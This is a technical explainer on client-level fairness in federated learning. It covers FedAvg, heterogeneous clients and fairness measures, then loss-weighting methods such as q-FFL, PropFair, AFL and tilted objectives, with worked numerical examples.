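# Fair aggregation in federated learning: weighting clients by loss and multi-objective gradient methods

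## Federated averaging and why clients end up with unequal accuracy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners, called clients, keep to themselves. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them with those of other clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is good training material but often too private to collect. By the end of 2019, Google was using federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019).

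The clients share one model, which often works well for some of them and badly for others, largely because of how the server combines their updates.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each selected client the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, written $w$).
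3. Each client trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the error on that batch falls fastest (the negative of the gradient), moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats.
4. The clients return their updates, meaning the change each has made to the parameters, and the server averages them.
5. The server applies the average to the shared model and starts again.

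When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most phones take part in at most one round. When the clients are organisations, there are perhaps two to a hundred of them, and they are nearly always available, so they can join every round.

In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, clients take many training steps before reporting to the server, because phones take longer to send data than to compute. A client with $n_k$ examples that goes through them $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps per round. With 600 examples, five passes and batches of ten, that is 300 steps. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients compute one gradient per round.

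Averaging separately trained models does not obviously work, so McMahan and colleagues tested it by training two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but it beat both when they started from the same parameters. FedAvg meets the second condition because every client starts each round from the same model.

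What all this approximately minimises is a weighted sum:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k F_k(w), \qquad \text{usually with } p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of clients, $n$ is the total number of examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the client loss, the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data. The weights $p_k$ add up to 1. With $p_k = n_k/n$, the sum equals the average loss over the pooled examples from all clients.

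The weighted sum of client losses does not depend on how the loss is divided among the clients. For two clients with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 0.2 give the same total as losses of 0 and 0.4.

### Why the shared model serves some clients badly

If every client held a random sample of the same data, a model that worked well for one would work about as well for the others. Real clients hold heterogeneous data, also called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues list several ways clients can differ. Their inputs can vary, as handwriting does between people. The mix of labels can vary too, since kangaroos appear in Australian photographs but rarely in those taken elsewhere. The same label can go with different inputs, as when parked cars are covered in snow in some places but not in others. The same input can also have different labels, because people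 disagree about whether a sentence is positive. Finally, some clients have far more data than others.

If clients differ only in their inputs, one model can in principle be right for all of them, but no single model can be if the same input has different correct answers for different clients. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) gives a minimal example of the second case. Two clients hold numbers from the same distribution, but one labels positive numbers 1 and the rest 0, while the other does the reverse. Any model that is right about a number for one client is wrong about it for the other, so their error rates always add up to 100%. If the clients have equal amounts of data, the FedAvg objective is 50% error for every model, so training can't improve it.

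If the first client instead holds 60% of the data and has error rate $e$, the objective becomes $0.6e + 0.4(1-e) = 0.4 + 0.2e$, which is smallest at $e = 0$. The best model under FedAvg is then always right for the first client and always wrong for the second. Most real cases are much milder, but weights of $n_k/n$ still make training favour the clients with the most data. Local training may add to this, since a client with ten times the data also takes ten times as many steps per round and will usually move its copy of the model further.

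Weighting clients equally does not remove the bias, because the model then leans towards the most common kind of client, as Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. In *FedMGDA+*, Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) make the more general criticism that FedAvg needs its weights before training starts, and that with data this uneven it is hard to know which weights reflect what people want.

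A client's influence also depends on selection, because a client that the server never picks has none, whatever its weight. Avent and colleagues point out that servers that keep only the fastest replies will over-represent newer phones, and therefore richer owners. They add that phones that connect at quiet hours may be selected too often.

A client can end up with a less accurate model by taking part in federated learning than by training alone. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) covers work in which this happened to some clients, typically those with plenty of data, which removes their reason to join. This is not the normal outcome, however. In *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026), a test on heart-disease data from five sites, the shared model matched or beat the local one at four of them. At the largest site, Framingham, the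 two were within half a percentage point on F1, a score that combines missed cases with false alarms.

### Measuring evenness

Client-level fairness is the evenness of a model's accuracy across clients. Li and colleagues define one model as fairer than another if its test accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_m$ on the $m$ clients are more uniform. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves "client-level fairness" for equal participation in training and calls evenness of accuracy "performance distribution fairness". Group fairness, by contrast, compares a model's results for people of different race, sex or age, regardless of which clients hold their data.

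The usual measure is the variance across clients,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (a_k - \bar{a})^2,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean accuracy. Researchers commonly report two more figures beside it: worst-10% accuracy, the mean over the tenth of clients that the model serves worst, and best-10% accuracy, the same for the tenth it serves best.

Take two models, each tested on ten clients:

| | Mean accuracy | Variance | Worst 10% | Best 10% |
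|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: nine clients at 95%, one at 40% | 89.5% | about 272 | 40% | 95% |
| Model B: ten clients at 88% | 88% | 0 | 88% | 88% |

For model A, nine clients sit 5.5 points above the mean and one sits 49.5 points below it, so the variance is $(9 \times 5.5^2 + 49.5^2)/10 = 272.25$ and the standard deviation is 16.5 points. Model A's average accuracy is 1.5 points higher than model B's. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 7 points for each of nine clients and raises it by 48 points for the tenth. These figures alone don't determine whether that is a good trade.

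These measures have weaknesses that affect how to read results. Variance can fall because the best-served clients lose accuracy, and ten clients at 40% would have a variance of 0. That is why Li and colleagues aim for more uniform accuracy at the same or a similar average. Jain's index, which comes from network engineering, equals 1 when all clients have the same accuracy. It is 0.97 for model A on the accuracies above, even though the model is wrong more often than right for one client in ten. Worst-10% accuracy shows this failure directly, but with ten clients it depends on a single client's test set. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) explains that researchers use worst-10% accuracy as the practical stand-in for max–min fairness, which aims to make the worst-off client as well off as possible.

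The gaps in practice are wide. Li and colleagues trained models with the ordinary FedAvg objective on four datasets and got these test accuracies:

| Dataset | Average | Worst 10% | Best 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 724 |
| Vehicle (readings from a sensor network) | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 291 |
| Sent140 (sentiment of tweets, by user) | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100.0% | 697 |
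| Shakespeare (next character, by speaking role) | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 82 |

The averages here are taken over examples rather than clients, so clients with more data count for more. Some of the spread in accuracy comes from chance rather than unfairness. If a model were right 65% of the time for every Twitter user and each user had ten test tweets, chance alone would produce a variance of about 228 in accuracy across users. The Vehicle figures look a lot like those for model A in the worked example, and the gap in Vehicle is harder to attribute to chance.

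### How researchers simulate different clients

Few real federated datasets are public, so most experiments split an ordinary public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label, cut the sorted list into pieces and gave each client two pieces, so most clients had images of only two digits.

The most common method now is the Dirichlet split, which draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Its one parameter, $\alpha$, sets how skewed the mixes are. As $\alpha$ grows, every client's mix approaches the overall one; as $\alpha$ approaches 0, each client holds a single class. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) tested this split on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,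 using 100 clients with 500 images each. FedAvg's accuracy fell as $\alpha$ shrank, to 30.1% in the most skewed setting, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data. Carrying over momentum from earlier rounds in the server's step raised the 30.1% to 76.9%. They measured accuracy on one balanced test set, so the results show that skew hurts the shared model, but not whether it hurts some clients more than others.

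A variant draws a separate set of client proportions for each class. In a five-client example in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a draw of 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03 sends 52% of one class to the second client and 3% to the fifth. Once every class has been split this way, the clients usually differ in size as well as in class mix.

Values of $\alpha$ in the literature range from 0.01 to 10,000, so readers need the value to know how skewed a Dirichlet split is. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports that values of 0.1 to 0.5 generally give highly skewed clients.

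Results on such splits probably carry over to real clients less well than the splits' popularity suggests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed $\alpha$ can make training look smoother and more accurate than it would be in deployment, and they recommend natural splits, which follow real boundaries such as the writer of a digit or the author of a tweet. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) object that the Dirichlet method varies only the mix of labels, whereas real clients also differ in how each class looks. They instead grouped images by visual similarity, without using labels. With ten clients on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image set, a standard measure of the distance between clients' images was 146 for their method, against 39 for a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$.

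Dirichlet splits also omit a difference between clients that bears directly on fairness, which is disagreement about the correct label. A cat is labeled "cat" on every client, so labels alone cannot create the conflict in the two-client example, where the model improves for one client by getting worse for the other.

### What a client can falsify

So far we have assumed that every client is honest. The server cannot verify this, because the data never leave the client. A malicious, or Byzantine, client can send the server anything. It can falsify three things.

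A malicious client can falsify its data, its update or its reported loss. It might label photographs of green cars as birds and then train exactly as instructed, which yields a harmful update. It can also skip training and send any list of numbers as its update. Under plain averaging, a client with a tenth of the weight can shift the shared model by any amount it chooses by sending a change ten times that size. Reporting a false loss gives a client no advantage under FedAvg, which does not use client losses to set its weights, but it can increase the client's influence when the server gives more weight to clients that report higher losses.

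Defences against model poisoning usually assume a setting like the one in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). The server is honest, and malicious clients make up less than half of the total, though they may coordinate and may know the current model. If they were a majority, they could determine what counts as normal. A single malicious client may have a negligible effect among millions of phones but could do enormous damage among ten hospitals.

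Defending against malicious clients conflicts with fairness. Many defences discard updates that lie far from the rest, and Avent and colleagues note that honest clients with unusual data can produce such updates. The shared model often already performs badly for these clients.

### Two answers and two disputes

Two main methods address unequal accuracy. Li and colleagues' q-fair federated learning (q-FFL) gives clients with higher loss more weight, an idea adapted from the fair sharing of network capacity. Hu and colleagues' FedMGDA+ treats each client's loss as a separate objective and aims to change the model only in directions that lower the loss of every participating client.

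Li and colleagues report much lower variance in accuracy across clients with the average almost unchanged, whereas Hu and colleagues accept that fixed weights may reach a higher average than their own method, FedMGDA+. Hu and colleagues also argue that a client can inflate its loss and so pull a loss-weighted model towards itself, and they claim that FedMGDA+ gives reasonable protection against this in practice.

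## Weighting clients by their loss: q-fair federated learning and its relatives

Network engineers faced a similar problem before federated learning existed. Dividing a network's capacity to move the most data in total can leave some users with almost nothing. To address this, they developed a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, which Li and colleagues applied to model training.

### How networks share capacity

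A connection through a network crosses one or more links. Each link has a fixed capacity, and the connections that cross it have to share. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, wanted computers at the edges of the internet to settle on fair rates without help from the routers in between, and for that they needed a definition of "fair". Two were current. Under max–min fairness, no user's rate can rise without lowering the rate of someone who has the same or less. The other is proportional fairness, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997. A set of rates $x^*$ is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible set $x$ would bring percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less:

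$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{x_i^*} \le 0$$

Mo and Walrand put both definitions into one family, now known as alpha-fairness. Each user with rate $x$ has the utility

$$U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \ln x & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the fair rates are those that maximise the sum of utilities. The slope of this function is $x^{-\alpha}$, which is the value of a little extra rate to a user who already has $x$. If one user has half the rate of another, a little extra counts $2^\alpha$ times as much for the slower one.

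At $\alpha = 0$ an extra unit of rate counts the same for every user, so the rule maximises total throughput. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule is proportional fairness. At $\alpha = 2$ the utility is $-1/x$, and since $1/x$ is the time a user needs to send one unit of data, the rule minimises the sum of these times, which engineers call harmonic mean fairness. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the rates approach the max–min fair ones.

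Mo and Walrand illustrate the choice with a network of two links and three connections. Connection 1 crosses both links, while connections 2 and 3 cross one link each. If both capacities are 1 and connection 1 gets rate $x$, the other two can each have $1 - x$. The sum of utilities is largest where $x^{-\alpha} = 2(1-x)^{-\alpha}$, which gives $x = 1/(1 + 2^{1/\alpha})$:

| $\alpha$ | Connection 1 | Connections 2 and 3 | Total |
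|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 each | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 each | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 each | 1.59 |
| $\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 1.5 |

People disagree about which row is fair, as Mo and Walrand admit, because connection 1 uses capacity on two links and each of the others uses capacity on one. If all three connections shared a single link, every $\alpha$ above 0 would give equal shares.

Later work gave reasons for using this family. In *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010) used five axioms for fairness measures to derive a larger family that contains both alpha-fairness and Jain's index. They also gave a precise meaning to the common belief that a larger $\alpha$ is fairer. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted alpha-fairness* (2013) gives a reason based on scale. If every link's capacity doubles, it is natural to want every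 user's rate to double too, and in many settings only the alpha-fair utilities, with or without a fixed weight for each user, have that property.

### The q-FFL objective

Li and colleagues propose treating the shared model as a resource that serves the clients, as a network serves its users. The operator wants to improve the model for badly served clients without giving up much overall performance, and how much to give up depends on the application. They see the existing alternatives as inadequate. Requiring identical accuracy on every client makes no sense when the clients' data differ so much, and guaranteeing each client a minimum accuracy would add a constraint per client, possibly millions in total. Optimising only for the worst-off client leaves no way to adjust the trade-off. Fixed weights don't work either, because which clients are badly served depends on the model, which changes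 during training.

Their objective, q-FFL, has one parameter, $q \ge 0$, and training minimises

$$f_q(w) = \frac{1}{q+1}\left(p_1 F_1(w)^{q+1} + \dots + p_m F_m(w)^{q+1}\right)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $F_k^{q+1}/(q+1)$ is $F_k^q \, \nabla F_k$, so

$$\nabla f_q(w) = \sum_{k=1}^m p_k \, F_k(w)^q \, \nabla F_k(w)$$

This is the FedAvg gradient with client $k$'s weight $p_k$ replaced by $p_k F_k^q$. The weights change with the losses during training, so a client loses most of its influence on the gradient once its loss becomes small.

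For two clients with equal $p_k$ and losses of 0.5 and 2, the table gives the second client's weight relative to the first. It also gives the loss that would produce the same objective value if both clients had it.

| $q$ | Relative weight of the second client | Equivalent even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.78 |
| $\infty$ | unlimited | 2 |

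At $q = 1$, a model with a loss of 1.4 on both clients has a lower objective value than the one with losses of 0.5 and 2, although its average loss is 0.15 higher. At $q = 0$, the objective is the average loss, so the model with losses of 0.5 and 2 has the lower value.

The case $q = 1$ has a simple interpretation when all clients have equal weight, $p_k = 1/m$. The objective is then half the mean of the squared losses. The variance of a set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so

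$$f_1(w) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^m F_k^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\bar{F}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F_1, \dots, F_m)\right)$$

where $\bar F$ is the mean loss. For losses of 0.5 and 2 the mean is 1.25 and the variance 0.5625, which gives $(1.5625 + 0.5625)/2 = 1.0625$. With $q = 1$, training minimises the squared mean and the variance together, at a fixed exchange rate of one to one. It is the variance of losses, however, and two clients with the same loss can have different accuracies.

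Multiplying every client's loss by ten leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, so the best model stays the same. This is the counterpart of the scaling property that singles out alpha-fairness in networks. Adding the same amount to every loss does change the ratios, which matters because real losses often can't reach zero under any model, for example when a client's labels are partly random. q-FFL keeps giving such a client extra weight for its unavoidable loss, just as it would if the model were serving the client poorly.

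The effect of a given $q$ depends on the dataset. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used values from 0.001 on the Shakespeare data to 5 on Vehicle. At $q = 0.001$, a client with 100 times another's loss gets less than half a percent more weight. Li and colleagues advise training with several values and choosing among the resulting models on validation data, and they suggest that each client could pick the model that suits it best.

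### Does a model behave like bandwidth?

*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) shows that q-FFL adapts the fairness rule from networks by setting $\alpha = -q$ and replacing utilities with losses, which one minimises. The network rule uses $\alpha \ge 0$, while q-FFL uses $\alpha \le 0$. Both optimise a plain sum when $\alpha = 0$ and $q = 0$. For very large $q$, q-FFL approaches minimising the largest loss, just as the network rule approaches maximising the smallest utility for very large $\alpha$.

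Between their extremes, q-FFL and $\alpha$-fairness do not match. Proportional fairness, $\alpha = 1$, would correspond to $q = -1$, where the objective becomes $\sum_k p_k \ln F_k$. Minimising that makes clients less equal. For two equally weighted clients, losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a product of 2/9, which is lower than the 1/4 from losses of 1/2 and 1/2, so the uneven pair has the lower objective. Q-FFL therefore has no version of proportional fairness, the best-known compromise in the network literature.

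A more basic doubt is whether a model is a resource of this kind. Capacity that one connection uses is unavailable to the others, but every client can use the whole model. If one set of parameters minimises every client's loss, no client has to give anything up, and every value of $q$ leads to that same model. Clients compete only over the values of the parameters, and only to the extent that their data favour different values.

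When they do conflict, a model can behave just like a link. In the two-client example from the previous section, the clients label the same numbers in opposite ways, so their error rates always add up to 1. Suppose the first client has 60% of the data and error rate $e$, and the loss is the error rate. Then q-FFL minimises $0.6e^{q+1} + 0.4(1-e)^{q+1}$, which gives $e = 1/(1 + 1.5^{1/q})$, the same form as the rate of connection 1 above. FedAvg puts all the errors on the second client. With q-FFL, the first client's error rate is 40% and the second's is 60% at $q = 1$, and they are 48% and 52% at $q = 5$. The error rate over all the data rises from 40% with FedAvg to 48% at $q = 1$ and 49.6% at $q = 5$.

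Real clients mostly lie somewhere between full agreement and this. I don't think the doubt sinks the approach.

Alpha-fairness can be applied to any set of achievable outcomes, including the client losses that some model can reach. In Mo and Walrand's network setting, however, capacities are fixed, the set of feasible rates is convex (any blend of two feasible divisions is also feasible), and exactly one division is best for each $\alpha$ above 0. With a neural network, nobody knows the set of reachable losses in advance, and it need not be convex. Unequal losses can also come from noisy labels or too few examples, which no way of dividing the model's capacity among clients can fix. The analogy is therefore a better reason to have an adjustable parameter than to call any one setting fair.

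### PropFair: restoring proportional fairness

Zhang and colleagues bring back the missing case by turning losses into utilities. They pick a ceiling $M$, define client $k$'s utility as $M - F_k$, and minimise

$$-\sum_{k} p_k \ln\left(M - F_k(w)\right)$$

PropFair weights a client's gradient by $p_k/(M - F_k)$, which grows as the loss $F_k$ approaches the ceiling $M$. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, so PropFair also looks for the Nash bargaining solution, John Nash's 1950 answer to how parties should divide the gains from cooperating. The product approaches zero if any client's utility does, so the best solution avoids serving any client very badly.

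Proportional fairness is appealing because it compares relative changes. If one client gains 2% while another of equal weight loses 1%, the change is worth making. In PropFair, though, the percentages depend on $M$. A fall in loss from 2 to 1 doubles the client's utility when $M = 3$ but raises it by only 12.5% when $M = 10$. If two clients have losses of 0.5 and 2, the one with the higher loss gets 2.5 times the other's weight at $M = 3$ and 1.2 times at $M = 10$, and the method approaches FedAvg as $M$ grows. Zhang and colleagues would rather use test accuracy as the utility, but training can't optimise it directly.

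The logarithm is undefined for a loss above $M$, so Zhang and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line once the loss comes within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $M$. This also caps the weight at $p_k/\epsilon$. In practice each client trains on the transformed loss of each batch, and the server averages as in FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, assuming, among other things, that the loss is at most $M/2$ on every batch. That bound keeps $1/(M - F_k)$ between $1/M$ and $2/M$, so the theorem covers only fairly gentle reweighting, in which no client gets more than twice another's weight, apart from differences in $p_k$.

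### AFL: minimising the worst loss

At the far end of the q-FFL scale is a method that came first. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, ask why anyone should train for the average over the pooled data, when the people who use the model may be a different mix. The phones that qualify for training may not be typical of those that will later use the model. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) prepares for any mix within a set $\Lambda$:

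$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^m \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of non-negative client weights that add up to 1. If $\Lambda$ contains every such list, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, and the problem becomes $\min_w \max_k F_k(w)$. Q-FFL approaches this as $q$ grows, because the largest loss dominates the sum. Li and colleagues describe AFL as q-FFL with a large enough $q$, which is exact only as $q \to \infty$. With a smaller $\Lambda$, AFL has a different objective.

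Mohri and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner, who adjusts $w$ to lower the weighted loss, and an opponent, who shifts $\lambda$ towards the clients with high losses. Their algorithm alternates small updates to $w$ and $\lambda$, projects $\lambda$ back onto $\Lambda$ after each update to it, and returns the average of the models it produced. For convex losses, the expected gap between the returned model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

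"Agnostic Federated Learning" (AFL) shows with a small example that FedAvg can fail on the worst mix of clients even with unlimited data. Every input is the same. The first client always has label 1, and the second has label 1 half the time and label 0 the other half. With equal weights, FedAvg learns to give label 1 a probability of 75%, which produces cross-entropy losses (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) of 0.29 for the first client and 0.84 for the second. AFL learns to give label 1 a probability of 50%, so both losses are 0.69.

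The same example is also an objection to AFL. The second client's labels are coin flips, so no model can get its loss below 0.69. AFL raises the first client's loss from 0.29 to 0.69 in order to lower the second's from 0.84 to 0.69, and the resulting model has learned nothing about a client that was perfectly predictable. Q-FFL with $q = 1$ stops partway, at a probability of about 67% and losses of 0.40 and 0.76.

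AFL also has a statistical weakness. Mohri and colleagues bound the gap between training loss and loss on new data, and the bound grows with skewness, their measure of how far the mixes in $\Lambda$ can depart from the clients' shares of the data. If $\Lambda$ contains every mix, the bound's term for chance error depends only on the size of the smallest client's dataset. One of their test datasets, census records split by education, has 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without, so the term is as large as it would be with only 413 examples in total. They therefore add a penalty for mixes far from the data shares. When there are very many clients, they recommend first grouping them into clusters.

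### Tilting: a parameter that works in both directions

The four researchers behind q-FFL later studied a related objective that can also reduce the influence of high losses. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define it for individual examples, and applied to clients it reads

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{t} \ln\left(\sum_{k} p_k \, e^{t F_k(w)}\right)$$

The gradient weights are proportional to $p_k e^{tF_k}$, so clients with high losses get more weight when $t$ is positive and less when it is negative. The objective tends to the average loss as $t$ goes to 0, to the largest loss as $t$ goes to plus infinity, and to the smallest as $t$ goes to minus infinity. If two clients have equal $p_k$ and losses of 0.5 and 2, the second has about 4.5 times the weight of the first at $t = 1$ and about a fifth of it at $t = -1$.

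In tilting, the relative weight of two clients depends on the difference between their losses, while in q-FFL it depends on the ratio. If the losses fall from 0.5 and 2 to 0.05 and 0.2, the second client still has four times the first's weight under q-FFL at $q = 1$, but under tilting at $t = 1$ it goes from about 4.5 times the weight to only 1.16 times. A $t$ that evens out the losses early in training may therefore do very little later.

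Negative tilting is meant for data that are wrong rather than just hard to fit. In one regression experiment, Li and colleagues replaced some of the target values with random numbers and used $t = -2$, so that the examples with the largest errors counted least. They note that this noise was random and that they had not studied adversarial corruption. They also combine the two signs in a two-level version, which can tilt negatively within each group, to reduce the influence of outliers, and positively between groups, to help those on which the model performs badly. In federated learning, a single tilt between clients cannot do both, because the size of the loss alone does not distinguish a client with unusual data from one with corrupt data.

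The objectives compare as follows, for equal $p_k$ and losses of 0.5 and 2:

| Method | What it minimises | Weight on client $k$'s gradient | Relative weight of the second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | $\sum_k p_k F_k$ | $p_k$ | 1 |
| PropFair, $M = 3$ | $-\sum_k p_k \ln(M - F_k)$ | $p_k/(M - F_k)$ | 2.5 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | $\sum_k p_k F_k^{q+1}/(q+1)$ | $p_k F_k^q$ | 4 |
| Tilting, $t = 1$ | $\frac{1}{t}\ln\sum_k p_k e^{tF_k}$ | proportional to $p_k e^{tF_k}$ | 4.5 |
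| AFL, every mix allowed | $\max_k F_k$ | all on the highest loss | unlimited |

### From objective to algorithm: q-FedSGD and q-FedAvg

To minimise the q-FFL objective, the server needs a step size for each round. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, gradient descent can safely take a step of $1/L$ times the gradient. Raising the losses to a power changes $L$, so each new $q$ would need its own search for a step size. With the two clients above and $q = 2$, the second client's gradient is multiplied by $2^2 = 4$, and a step size that suited $q = 0$ could badly overshoot.

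Li and colleagues avoid the search with a bound. If the gradient of $F$ has constant $L$, then at any point $w$ the constant for $F^{q+1}/(q+1)$ is at most

$$L_q(w) = L\,F(w)^q + q\,F(w)^{q-1}\,\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2$$

The proof differentiates $F^q \nabla F$ once more, which gives two terms. The first is $F^q$ times the second derivative of $F$, whose size is at most $L$. The second is $qF^{q-1}$ times the outer product of the gradient with itself, whose size is $\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2$. A client can compute everything in the formula except $L$. The operator tunes the step size once, at $q = 0$, sets $L$ to the inverse of that step size, and reuses this $L$ for every other $q$.

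The simpler of the two algorithms, q-FedSGD, runs a round like this:

1. The server picks $K$ clients at random, client $k$ with probability $p_k$, and sends them the current model $w^t$. Because $p_k$ already affects who takes part, it does not appear again below.
2. Each selected client computes its loss $F_k(w^t)$ and its gradient $\nabla F_k(w^t)$.
3. It computes a weighted gradient and a bound on the curvature:
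$$\Delta_k = F_k^q \, \nabla F_k, \qquad h_k = q F_k^{q-1} \lVert \nabla F_k \rVert^2 + L F_k^q$$
4. It sends both to the server. $\Delta_k$ is as long as the model, and $h_k$ is a single number.
5. The server divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second and takes that step:
$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \frac{\sum_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k h_k}$$

The last line is the usual rule, gradient divided by curvature, for the sum of the selected clients' objectives.

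Take the two clients with losses of 0.5 and 2 again, let their gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have length 1, and set $L = 1$. At $q = 0$, each $\Delta_k$ is the plain gradient and each $h_k$ is 1, so the server subtracts $(g_1 + g_2)/2$ from the model. At $q = 1$, the weighted gradients are $0.5g_1$ and $2g_2$. The curvature bounds are $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and $1 + 2 = 3$. The server subtracts

$$\frac{0.5\,g_1 + 2\,g_2}{4.5} \approx 0.11\,g_1 + 0.44\,g_2$$

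The second client now has four times the influence of the first, and the step is also shorter. If the two gradients point the same way, its length falls from 1 to 0.56, and at $q = 5$ it would be 0.29. Li and colleagues warn that a larger $q$ may slow training, though they saw no significant slowdown at the values they recommend. If the gradients point in opposite directions, FedAvg's step is zero, while q-FedSGD with $q = 1$ moves 1/3 of a unit in the second client's descent direction. A small enough step in that direction raises the first client's loss, and q-FFL does not prevent this.

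Sending one gradient per round is slow for the reason that led McMahan and colleagues to FedAvg, so the second algorithm, q-FedAvg, lets clients train locally. A selected client starts from $w^t$, runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own loss $F_k$ for $E$ passes, and ends at $\bar w_k$. It then computes

$$\Delta w_k = L\,(w^t - \bar w_k)$$

and puts $\Delta w_k$ wherever $\nabla F_k$ stood in step 3. The loss in the formulas is still the loss of the model it received, $F_k(w^t)$. At $q = 0$, $L$ cancels and the new model is the plain average of the clients' models, as in FedAvg.

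Li and colleagues call this substitution a heuristic. It is exact in one case, when the client takes a single full gradient step of size $1/L$, because then $w^t - \bar w_k = \nabla F_k / L$ and $\Delta w_k$ is the gradient. After hundreds of small steps, $\Delta w_k$ is a sum of gradients from many different points, and the bound on curvature gives no guarantee about it. Clients could instead train locally on $F_k^{q+1}$ itself, but stochastic gradient descent relies on the loss being an average over examples, so that a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. $F_k^{q+1}$ is a power of an average, and raising a batch's loss to the same power gives a biased estimate.

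Even for q-FedSGD, the bound holds only at the point $w^t$, not along the whole step, so it does not guarantee that the objective falls. The support for both algorithms is experimental. With its step size carried over from $q = 0$, q-FedSGD converged about as well as gradient descent with a hand-tuned step size. Q-FedAvg needed fewer rounds than q-FedSGD in most cases. The exception was the synthetic dataset, where Li and colleagues suspect that very different clients moved their copies of the model too far apart.

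In both algorithms, $\Delta_k$ and $h_k$ are where a client could inflate its loss, as Hu and colleagues object.

### What Li and colleagues prove

The theory assumes equal client weights and a model that minimises the objective exactly. It covers how even the training losses are across clients, not test accuracy, which the paper uses to define fairness.

Li and colleagues' first result is that the variance of the losses is smaller at $q = 1$ than at $q = 0$, though their proof shows only that it is no larger. The model that is best for $q = 1$ has the lowest possible mean of squared losses, and the model that is best for $q = 0$ has the lowest possible mean loss. Going from the second model to the first, the mean square therefore cannot rise and the mean cannot fall. Variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so it cannot rise either. The two variances are equal whenever one model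 is best for both values of $q$. The same two facts show that the cosine similarity between the list of losses and a list of ones, another measure of evenness, cannot fall. Neither result requires the losses to be convex.

For other values of $q$ they measure how even the losses are by the entropy of the clients' shares of the total loss, which is highest when all the shares are equal. For convex losses with positive curvature in every direction, they prove that a small increase in $q$ cannot lower the entropy of the losses raised to the same power as in the objective. With only two clients, they prove that no increase in $q$, small or large, can lower the entropy of the losses themselves. They conjecture that this also holds for three or more clients.

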